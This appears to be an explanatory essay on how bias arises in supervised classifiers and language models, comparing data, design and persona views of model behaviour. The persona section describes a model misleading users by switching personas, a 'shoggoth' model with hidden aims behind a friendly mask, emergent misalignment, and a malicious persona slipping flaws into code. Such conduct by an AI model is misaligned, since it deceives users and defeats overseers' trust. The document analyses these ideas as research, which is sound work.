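# Which intuitions from supervised classifiers still hold for pretrained and fine-tuned models

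## How classifiers and foundation models are trained, and what bias means for each

Machine learning builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. For years its most familiar product was the classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "hire" or "reject". Research on bias in machine learning developed around classifiers, and it led to the simple view that a model learns to copy the labels people give it and that its faults come from its data.

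Most AI systems that people now talk to are foundation models. Developers pretrain such a model on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. Large language models, which take in and produce text, are the main example. Their training has several stages, and the source of feedback changes along the way, so it is unclear whether the simple picture of classifier training still describes them.

### A hiring classifier

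The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses a toy example of a hiring committee that wants to predict how good an employee each applicant would make. The inputs are the applicant's college grade average and interview score. The label, taken from the records of past hires, is their average performance rating after two years. Training finds a rule that turns the inputs into a predicted rating. The simplest rule is a weighted sum of the two inputs, and training sets the weights.

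The loss is a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the labels. A common choice is the squared loss, (r(x) − y)², where r(x) is the prediction and y is the label. If managers gave someone a 3.0, a prediction of 3.8 has a loss of 0.64 and a prediction of 3.1 has a loss of 0.01. Training picks the weights with the smallest total loss over all the past employees. The committee then turns the rule into a classifier by choosing a cutoff, hiring people who score above it and rejecting those below.

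A small loss on the training records doesn't show that the rule will work on new cases, since a flexible enough rule could memorise the records. Developers therefore test the rule on records they held back from training. The theory behind this test assumes that the training cases and the new cases come from the same fixed population, so a good result is evidence only about applicants who resemble the people in the records.

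The loss rewards agreement with the label, which here is a manager's rating and can differ from the quality of the work. In the textbook's version, the applicants fall into two groups, drawn as triangles and squares, and the squares have lower ratings. The classifier has no input for group membership, yet it selects triangles more often. The lower ratings may come from prejudiced managers, a workplace hostile to squares, or differences in schooling, and we can't tell which from the records alone. If prejudice is the reason, a classifier that scores perfectly on the test has reproduced that prejudice exactly. The simple picture comes from cases like this one, where it is correct.

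### One language model, stage by stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the data and code for every training stage, so we can tell fairly exactly where each training signal came from. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers.

**Pretraining.** Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the objective as maximising Σ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁). Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to make the sum of these terms over the whole text as large as possible.

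Pretraining is still classification in form. The possible labels are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the correct one is whichever token the writer used next. An enormous number of writers take the place of annotators without knowing it, and developers also shape the labels by deciding whose text to include and how often to repeat it. Ettinger and colleagues used up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, then added 100 billion more, chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering. The smaller set raised the maths score of their 7-billion-parameter model from 23.5 to 59.8, so the amount of data is evidently a poor guide to its influence, at least on skills.

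The result is a base model, and base models can be awkward to use. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a good example. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", the base version of GPT-3 might continue with "(2 points)", because such a sentence often appears in an exam. (The Olmo base model is a less pure case, since its developers deliberately mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of its data.)

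**Supervised fine-tuning.** Next the developers train the model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now in good answers to requests. Olmo 3 Think had about 2.3 million such examples, and other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. The developers removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. For one large set of programming problems, they also kept only the answers that passed test cases written by GPT-4.1.

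Supervised fine-tuning looks most like training the hiring classifier. According to CSET, it can teach a model to imitate human performance but not to exceed it, and if people often make errors on a task, the model will learn those errors too.

In **preference training**, developers train the model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, set the pattern. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for fine-tuning and then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores how much a person would like a given answer, and then trained the language model to maximise that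 score rather than to match a correct text.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these preferences belonged to the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even this small group did not share a single set of preferences.

Three years later, people were largely no longer involved in this step. For Olmo 3 Think, the team gave each of 200,000 prompts to a strong model with 32 billion parameters and a weak one with 0.6 billion, and treated the strong model's answer as the preferred one without anyone comparing the two. The team then used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, according to the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026). One result from this stage is hard to reconcile with the idea that models copy what they are trained on. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned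 their model further on the strong model's answers alone, it got worse. Pairing the same kind of answers with bad ones made it better, and the larger Olmo model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2 to 70.7.

**Reinforcement learning with checkers.** Olmo 3 Think then went through one more round of training, on roughly 100,000 prompts. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. For maths, a program compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, the score comes from running tests. For general conversation, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. The maths checker scores only the result, not the reasoning, so its supervision is very different from a contractor's ranking or a sample answer.

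**Use with examples in the prompt.** After training, a user can still steer the model through the prompt. For example, they could paste in the grades, interview scores and ratings of five past employees and ask for the rating of a sixth. This is in-context learning, and *Large Language Models* stresses that, unlike fine-tuning, it does not change the weights. The model is no longer being trained to match a target or maximise a reward. The five records become part of the preceding text on which the next token depends, so whoever writes the prompt supplies the signal.

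It is hard to tell how typical Olmo is, because commercial developers disclose much less, and some may rely more heavily on human raters. Still, "the labels" for a single model can now include text people wrote on the web, answers from another developer's model, which of two models was larger, and whether a program ran.

### Three meanings of bias

The word "bias" causes at least as much confusion as the word "label", and three of its senses need to be separated. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 of them gave no working definition. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does define it, but the definition covers results that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate", which are different problems.

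The oldest technical sense of bias is *statistical error*. An estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a shop whose delivery estimates are always a few hours too early. Bias in this sense need not involve any social group.

Most public argument about bias concerns *unequal treatment or results between groups*. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which introduces bias tests in Spanish and Catalan, adopts a definition of social bias as unequal treatment between social groups that arises from historical and structural differences in power. In the hiring example, this kind of bias is the lower selection rate for squares. Researchers have proposed dozens of formal measures of such gaps.

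*Stereotyped association* is a link between a group and a trait, such as between women and nursing. Barocas and colleagues translated sentences from English into Turkish, which has gender-neutral pronouns, and back again. The translation engines produced "he" or "she" according to the occupation. The share of women in each job and the general habit of writing "he" when the gender is unknown almost perfectly predicted which pronoun appeared. A language model acquires links like these through ordinary training, because it learns what words mean largely from the words that appear around them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account of implicit bias in people, as a by-product of tracking which things occur together.

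Many definitions, including the one in *EsBBQ and CaBBQ*, count stereotyping as one kind of social bias. This section treats it separately because a system can be biased in one sense but not another. A hiring classifier could predict managers' ratings with no statistical error and still select far fewer squares. The translation engines' pronouns matched the labour market fairly well, and nobody lost a job because of them, but the output was still a stereotype. Training alone cannot distinguish stereotypes from knowledge. Barocas and colleagues point out that "smoking goes with cancer" and "girls like pink" are both patterns in the data, and only a social judgment makes the first knowledge and the second a stereotype.

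The senses of bias also apply differently to the two kinds of model. A classifier has a fixed set of outputs and, usually, a recorded outcome to compare them with, so statistical error and group gaps are both straightforward to compute. A base model's predictions are compared with the actual text, so if it predicts prejudiced text accurately, it has made no error by its training objective. When a chatbot gives career advice, there may be no recorded outcome to compare the advice with. Stereotyped associations are easy to look for in a language model because they appear in the probabilities it gives to different words. Whether they lead to unequal results depends on what people use the model for.

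### Proxies and fairness through unawareness

The hiring classifier had no input for group membership, and many people's first thought is that this should be enough to make it fair. This idea, usually called fairness through unawareness, holds that a model is fair if it does not use the protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex or religion on which the law forbids discrimination. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, calls it the folk theory of fair machine learning and gives the example of not giving the model race as an input.

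The problem is that other inputs, called proxies, can carry the same information. In a segregated city, postcode is a proxy for race, and in the hiring example, the grade average correlates with group membership. Even weak proxies can be informative in combination. Barocas and colleagues mention visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States when they wrote. One visit is very weak evidence, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such clues. Suppose two equally large groups differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed features. The best guess from one feature identifies the right group 54% of the time. This rises to 84% with 100 features and 98% with 400.

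If a developer deletes the protected attribute from a dataset with many columns and retrains, the new classifier can infer the attribute from the remaining columns and end up essentially the same as the old one. Deleting the proxies for the attribute as well removes useful information, because many of them matter for the task. For example, the age at which someone started programming correlates with gender, but also with how much programming they have done.

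A language model's input is text, so there is no demographic column to delete, and people's background shows in how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed that dialect alone can trigger bias in language models against speakers of African-American English. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three models that had been through post-training, the stages after pretraining, which developers use partly to discourage racist output. They took 2,019 tweets in African-American English, each paired with a standard American English version of the same meaning, and asked the models to rate every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The prompts did not name the dialect, but the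 models still rated the standard versions higher on the positive traits. The gap grew when the models rated the two versions side by side, which is closer to how an employer would use a model to rank applicants. Naming the dialect tended to widen the gap further, so leaving the label out helped somewhat, but the models were still far from fair.

The size of the effect may be overstated, because paid workers wrote the standard versions as paraphrases of real tweets, and a tidy paraphrase may look more articulate than a spontaneous post for reasons that have little to do with dialect. Dialect also seems to be a proxy for social standing as well as race. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models linked both African-American English and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative words about housing than standard American English with the same meaning. The pattern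 was less consistent for Standard Nigerian English, which signals the same nationality and race as the vernacular but has prestige within Nigeria. A test that varies only a speaker's stated race would therefore miss part of the problem.

### The intuitions to test

Seven intuitions apply the simple picture of classifiers to foundation models, but not all of them began as accepted beliefs about classifiers. The belief that bias comes only from data was disputed even for classifiers, where the choice of loss or tuning method can also favour one group. The intuition about prompts was added by analogy, since an ordinary classifier has no prompt.

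1. Models copy their labels, mistakes included.
2. Bias enters a model only through its data.
3. The fine-tuning data decides how the finished model behaves.
4. Narrow training has narrow effects.
5. Training on human judgments reproduces those judgments.
6. Examples in a prompt act like training data.
7. Fairness measures made for classifiers carry over to foundation models.

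## Three views of where a model's behaviour comes from

People who disagree about these intuitions usually have a more basic disagreement about what makes a trained model behave as it does. Some researchers hold that a model mirrors its data. Others hold that developers' choices about how to train, test and use a model create bias too. A newer view, specific to language models, is that fine-tuning selects a character the model learned to write during pretraining. These views overlap. For example, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, has argued that data matters a great deal but is only part of the problem.

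### The data view

In June 2020 someone posted a public demo of PULSE, a Duke University system that turns a blurry photo of a face into a sharp one. Many different sharp faces would shrink to the same blurry image, so PULSE has to pick one that looks realistic. When a user entered a pixelated photo of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" (Synced, 2020). The network behind PULSE had learned mostly from photos of white people. LeCun wrote that if the exact same system were trained on photos from Senegal, everyone would look African. This thought experiment changes only the photos, so if the bias flips, the photos must have determined its direction.

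LeCun also made a historical argument, according to The Gradient's account of the exchange. In older systems, engineers chose by hand which image features a model would use, and their choices reflected their assumptions. Deep learning systems learn their own features from raw pixels. LeCun thought this removed most of the designer's influence and left data as the primary source of bias. He said that choosing one standard kind of network over another would not make a system favour certain types of people. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category, which forces it to learn the features that matter for all of them.

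The PULSE team also blamed the data. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Image Resolution in Black and White*, the team retrained the system on a more diverse dataset, and its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%. This fits LeCun's explanation reasonably well, although the 11-point range suggests that the new photos did not remove all the disparity.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known version of the data view for language models. It traces web text from its writers to the model trained on it, and finds that each step favours people whose views already dominate. Internet users are younger than the world's population and more likely to live in rich countries. The text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users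 were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some people off the big sites and onto smaller ones, which a web crawl is less likely to pick up because fewer links lead to them.

Filtering then removes more text. The developers of one large dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removed a lot of pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people use some of those words about themselves. A model also continues to reflect the attitudes of the period its text comes from while social movements change how people talk. Bender, Gebru and colleagues call this "value-lock".

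So if a model mirrors its training text, it reflects some people much more than others. Bender, Gebru and colleagues expected language models to "reproduce and even amplify" the biases in their text, and worried that the output would end up in the training data of later models. They called such a model a stochastic parrot because, in their account, it strings together bits of language according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". If that is right, a model has no basis for filtering out a prejudice that its text keeps repeating.

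The phrase became famous, partly because Google fired some of the people who wrote the paper. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) describes following the phrase's use on social media over the five years since. The paper's claim about meaning has held up less well than its claim about data, because a model like Olmo 3 could not get through most of a mathematics competition by stitching phrases together haphazardly. But the claim about data doesn't depend on the claim about meaning. A model that understood every sentence it read could still learn from those sentences that doctors are men.

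LeCun and the parrots paper both attribute a model's biases largely to its data, but they draw very different conclusions. LeCun proposed an engineering step, balancing the categories. The Verge reported that he also considered bias far more serious in a deployed product than in an academic paper. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to change how they collect text, by choosing what to include rather than scraping everything and filtering it afterwards, and by collecting only as much as they can afford to document. They also doubted that anyone could write down the right list of categories to balance or test, because most tests start from the groups that American law protects, and the groups that matter vary between countries.

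Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, go further and argue that there is no unbiased data to aim for. In 2015 Facebook's software cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North American users because it classified their names as not "real". More Indigenous names in the training data would have helped, but would not have settled who gets to decide what a real name is, or whether Facebook needed a real-name policy at all. Similarly, a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone may still harm a group that the police watch too closely.

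*LLMs Are Biased Because They Are LLMs* (Resnik, 2025) presents a version of the data view in which bias doesn't require flawed text. It starts from a value-free sense of bias, a predisposition towards some choices before any evidence comes in. The less a system's behaviour on an input departs from that predisposition, the more biased it is. A language model gets its predispositions from text, so on this definition better text would change its predispositions, but the model would always have some.

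### The design view

Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered LeCun on Twitter within a day. "I'm sick of this framing," she wrote. "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred him to a tutorial she had given and to the many scholars who had already explained the point. LeCun replied that he had never said systems were biased *only* when data is biased. He listed the data, the features, the model's architecture, the training objective, and how people deploy the model as causes of bias against social groups.

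LeCun and Gebru both said that data is not the only cause, but they disagreed about how much the other causes matter. LeCun continued to call data the primary cause. In an interview that Miceli and colleagues quote, Gebru also includes non-technical causes, such as who has data and who has access to models.

Several researchers who joined the thread gave more specific reasons to doubt that data comes first. El Mahdi El Mhamdi imagined training a system like PULSE on the whole American population, to rule out a skewed sample, and argued that the faces would still depend on the loss. A small example with invented numbers shows how changing the loss can change the face even when the data stays the same. Suppose ten sharp faces fit a blurry image equally well. On a scale of skin darkness from 0 to 1, seven of them are at 0.2 and three are at 0.8. A system that minimises the squared loss does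 best by giving the average, which is 0.38. A system that minimises the absolute difference does best by giving the median, which is 0.2, and the three darker faces then have no effect on the output. El Mhamdi expected the absolute loss to produce more Black faces, but in this example it produces a lighter face than the squared loss does.

Others used LeCun's own proposals to argue against him. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that showing a network equal numbers of examples from each category is itself a choice about the algorithm. Charles Isbell granted that learned features might reduce the designer's bias, but noted that if engineers can no longer build in what they know about a problem, they depend on finding perfect data.

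The Senegal thought experiment shows that the data determines which group a system gets wrong, but the program may still affect how badly the system performs on whichever group is rare. A better-designed system might do tolerably on white faces after training on photos from Senegal, and on Black faces after training on PULSE's original photos.

Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI developers to account, focused on the decisions people made around the model. The PULSE team had apparently released the system without checking how it handled people of colour, and she told The Verge that the "negligence of not testing" was astounding. In a later Twitter thread, summarised in Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is (… and what it is not)*, she argued that somebody decides every part of a system, including what task to set and how to turn it into something a computer can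 predict. In the hiring example, someone decided to predict managers' ratings before anyone collected any records.

Raji's list includes two technical biases that better data does not automatically fix. Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups for whom the same inputs mean different things. Evaluation bias arises when they test a model on cases unlike those it will be used on. Her account also covers how people use the output. Judges in Kentucky had a tool that recommended whether to grant bail, and they overrode its recommendations for release more often when the defendant was Black. That gap would have appeared even if the tool had been unbiased.

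The idea is much older than the Twitter argument. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 divided bias in computer systems into bias that already exists in society, bias from technical constraints, and bias that emerges when people use the system.

The most careful statement of the design view is Sara Hooker's essay *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), written when she was a researcher at Google Brain. She begins with what developers would need to fix bias by fixing data. They would have to know in advance which sensitive features cause the trouble, and they would need complete labels for those features and every proxy so that they could rebalance or reweight the examples. She thinks both conditions are rarely feasible with real datasets. Nobody can label everything in millions of images or pages of text. Racial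 categories also differ between datasets, and many people find it intrusive to be asked for theirs, so the labels are incomplete or wrong.

If developers can never fully clean the data, the harm depends on how the remaining flaws interact with the model's design. Hooker points out that most real datasets have a few very common kinds of case and a long tail of rare ones. A model has limited capacity, and standard training rewards average accuracy, so the capacity goes mostly to the common cases. Networks also tend to learn rare and difficult cases late in training. Stopping early to save time or avoid memorisation therefore reduces accuracy mainly in the tail, including for any minority group that falls there. Hooker makes similar arguments about shrinking a model to run on cheaper hardware and about adding noise to protect privacy.

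This is a good answer to LeCun's remark that a choice of network won't favour certain types of people. Any choice that gives up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones will hurt people who are rare in the data, even if the choice has nothing to do with people.

A defender of the data view could reply that Hooker's cases all begin with an imbalance in the data, and that the same decisions would do much less harm with balanced data. That seems true, and Hooker does not ask anyone to ignore the data. She argues on practical grounds that the tail will persist and that changing the design is often easier than labelling everything. She also worries that the engineers who design and train models can treat bias as somebody else's job if they see it as a dataset problem.

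With foundation models, it gets harder to say which decisions count as data and which as design. The list of 400 banned words is a few lines of code, but its whole effect is on the data. The decision to build Olmo 3's preference data by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak one's also takes effect through the data. *Bias in the Machine?* restates Hooker's argument and extends it to fine-tuning as a stage that can reproduce and worsen bias. Some of the dispute between LeCun and his critics is therefore about what to call these decisions. The rest is about whether two teams with the same text could end up with models that differ in how biased they are.

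### The persona view

The first two views developed around classifiers and image systems, while the third came from people trying to understand chatbots. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a version of the third view that they and others at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had found useful for several years. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit earlier forms of it to Andreas (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024), and the pseudonymous writers janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025).

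The argument starts from the claim that a model that predicts web text well learns to write as many different characters, called personas, because the web is full of text by and about people with different aims, tempers and levels of knowledge. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. The model continued the story with David facing a dilemma and writing a lukewarm reference. To produce that, it had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

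A base model can already play an assistant, given a suitable prompt. An early method was to paste in fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant and let the model continue a fifteenth. The model is still predicting text, but the most likely continuation is now a helpful answer. On the persona view, the later training stages have a similar but permanent effect. They adjust how the model represents one character, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with.

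On the data view, a training example teaches the model to give that output to similar inputs, whereas on the persona view it is evidence about who is speaking. Berglund and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that separates the two views fairly well. They trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so in training. A model that only copied would have learned to write sentences about Pangolin instead.

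Marks and colleagues also discuss a strict version of the idea, in which fine-tuning works roughly like Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule tells you how far to shift your belief in each of several explanations when new evidence arrives. Here the explanations are personas, and the evidence is a training example with input x and output y:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

A persona's new weight is its prior weight times the chance that the persona would give output y to input x, rescaled so that all the weights add up to one.

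Suppose there are only two personas, an honest assistant with a prior weight of 99% and a malicious one with 1%. (These numbers and the ones below are invented.) In a training example, a user asks for ordinary code and the response contains a security flaw. The honest assistant would do this by accident 1% of the time, and the malicious one would do it 50% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for honest and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for malicious. The malicious share is now 0.005 / 0.0149, or about 34%. A second such example raises it to about 96%, because each example multiplies the odds of malice by 50.

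Now suppose the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps to teach a class on security, and that either assistant would have complied. Each example then multiplies both weights by one, so the malicious share stays at 1% however many examples the model sees. The persona view therefore predicts different results depending on whether the user asked for the flaw. The code could be identical in both cases, so someone who thinks models copy the outputs they were trained on has no obvious reason to expect that difference.

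Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. They also use it to explain inoculation prompting, which prevents much of this misalignment by rewording the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour.

The arithmetic makes the view look more precise than it is. Real training changes a model in many small steps, so we shouldn't expect two examples to make it malicious. More seriously, the answer depends on which personas you include. If you add a careless assistant who also produces the flaw half the time, and give it a prior weight of 10% taken from the honest one's share, then after two examples it has about 91% of the weight and the malicious assistant only 9%. Further examples of the same kind will hardly change this, because the careless and malicious assistants are equally likely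 to produce the flaw.

Bayes' rule could account for both a model that turned malicious and one that only turned sloppy. The view predicts an outcome only if someone judges, before seeing how the model turns out, whether the flaws in the training data look like accidents or sabotage.

### How much the persona view explains

Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete their account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. At the other end, the model is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction that a popular internet image shows wearing a friendly mask. In this view, the model has its own aims, perhaps very strange ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them.

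The middle view is that a simple mechanism, which the paper calls a router, switches between personas. In one of the paper's examples, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob tells the truth and Alice never gets the question, so the system misleads people even though neither persona is dishonest. Someone who studied only the personas could therefore miss the deception.

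Some evidence from models' internals favours the persona view. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like an AI assistant. The same direction already exists in the base versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Other researchers compared models before and after post-training and found that most internal features carry over, and in one study fewer than 1% were new. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret, so researchers may be finding those and missing others.

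Other evidence shows that post-training changes more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the task. Heads meant a simple probability exercise, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message, so it was writing as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal odds. If post-training had only swapped a nicer Assistant into a model that predicts text, the odds would be expected to stay about equal. The experiment can't show whether the Assistant's preferences spread into everything the model writes or the model itself acquired preferences.

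Mistakes that no person would make are also a problem for the persona view. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, first said no, then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to limited ability. On their account, the model is trying to write a competent character and failing, much as a novelist who is bad at physics writes a physicist who gets things wrong. That is plausible for arithmetic. But if human-like behaviour counts as support for the view and other behaviour counts as a failed attempt at it, very little could count against the view.

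The objection most likely to grow in importance concerns reinforcement learning. Networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves, with no human games. They pursue a goal very effectively without having a persona. Olmo 3's maths checker gave a similar kind of reward. Early on, the easiest way to earn that reward may be to write like a careful mathematician. Once a model reasons as well as the best writers in its training text, the attempts that earn more reward will be ones none of those writers would have produced. Training then has no persona left to select and has to build something new.

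It is unclear how far this has already happened. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that later training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. However, Donoway and colleagues (2025) found small models that seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training will allow more behaviour that doesn't come from a persona. But they also say personas might last because training tends to reuse what is already there, much as evolution made wings and flippers from the same forelimb bones. Developers scaled up post-training a lot during 2025, and they did not notice the persona model getting worse at predicting what assistants do. Their impression is some evidence, since they work with these systems every day,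 but they did not measure it.

Most of this work is about malice, deceit and odd behaviour, and the persona view's implications for prejudice are less clear. A stereotype could belong to a character. The model can write as a bigot, and fine-tuning can make it much less likely to do so. Or the stereotype could be part of what the model has learned more generally about which words go together. A kind and fair-minded Assistant might then still have it, as many such people do. The dialect bias that Kondapally and colleagues found in post-trained models looks more like the second case.

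### What each view predicts

None of these researchers addressed all seven intuitions, so the table extends their views to some questions they did not ask.

| Question | Data view | Design view | Persona view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models copy the errors in their labels? | Yes | Depends on the loss and the length of training | Mainly errors that suggest a certain kind of writer |
| Does bias enter only through the data? | Mostly | No | Data supplies the personas, and later training chooses among them |
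| Does fine-tuning remove the biases of pretraining? | Only with enough new data | Depends on the method | It makes biased personas less likely but does not delete them |
| Does narrow training have narrow effects? | Yes | Depends on the training set-up | No, if the examples reveal character |
| Does preference training reduce bias? | Only if the raters are less biased than the text | Depends on what the reward leaves out | Yes, if raters prefer a fairer persona |
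| Do examples in a prompt work like training data? | Yes, as more text to imitate | Depends on how someone writes the prompt | Yes, as temporary evidence about who is speaking |
| Do fairness measures made for classifiers still apply? | Yes, if the test cases match real use | Only together with a study of how people use the model | Only in part, because a new prompt can bring out a different persona |

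## Do models copy the errors in their labels?

A classifier can be much more or much less accurate than the labels it was trained on, depending mostly on whether the mistakes in them follow a pattern. So the first of the seven intuitions, that models copy their labels, including the mistakes, was never quite right even for ordinary classifiers.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a company labels past applicants as qualified or unqualified, and the applicants' records contain enough information to tell which they are. A clerk then flips 20% of the labels at random. About 80% of the qualified applicants are still labeled "qualified", and about 80% of the unqualified applicants are still labeled "unqualified". A model that learns these proportions and outputs the likelier label will classify every applicant correctly, even though a fifth of its training labels were wrong. Mistakes like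 the clerk's are called *random label error*. They follow no pattern, so they tend to cancel out.

Now suppose the clerk is careful, but prejudiced managers marked 60% of the qualified applicants from one group as unqualified. This is *systematic label error*, where the mistakes follow a pattern. If the records show who belongs to that group, directly or through proxies, "unqualified" is the more likely label for a qualified member, so the model rejects all of them. The managers marked 40% of them as qualified, so the model has made the error worse than it was in the labels.

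If the managers had wrongly marked only 40% of the group's qualified applicants as unqualified, the same model would accept all of the qualified applicants, but its probabilities would still reflect the prejudice. It would give a qualified member of the group a 60% chance of being qualified and other qualified applicants nearly 100%, so a company that hired the top-ranked applicants would still pass over the group. Whether a model repeats the errors in its labels therefore depends partly on how the developer turns its probabilities into decisions.

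*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covers random errors that are spread evenly over the wrong classes. It proves that, with enough data, certain neural networks still reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. It is so high for ten because, even if 80% of the labels are wrong, the correct class still gets 20% of them and each wrong class gets only about 9%.

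Image classifiers had already shown this kind of robustness in practice. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At the highest noise level, about 11 labels in every 101 were correct, compared with about 10 if every label had been random. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images at the time, still got 91% of a clean test set right, while the simplest model they tried got about 40%.

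The network can learn despite many random wrong labels because they push its weights in many different directions during training. Those pushes roughly cancel, leaving a small, consistent push from the correct labels. However, the network needs more data. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images with 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with 50.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others, for example the digits that a network most easily confuses with the right one. Accuracy hardly fell until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one, the same threshold as in the hiring example. However, their wrong labels depended only on the digit, not on the particular image. A prejudiced manager's mistakes depend on who the applicant is, so most labels can be right overall even when most of those for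 one group are wrong. If that group's qualified members are 5% of all applicants and managers mislabel 60% of them, 97% of the labels are correct and the model still rejects every qualified member of the group.

### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

The networks in those experiments started from random weights, so the labels were their only source of information about the task. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning. It might need the labels only to identify the task, in which case wrong labels could do less harm.

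Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and its labels contain many mistakes.
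2. Fine-tune a much stronger pretrained model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A student no more accurate than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. In one of the smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and 74.9%, for a score of about 0.42.

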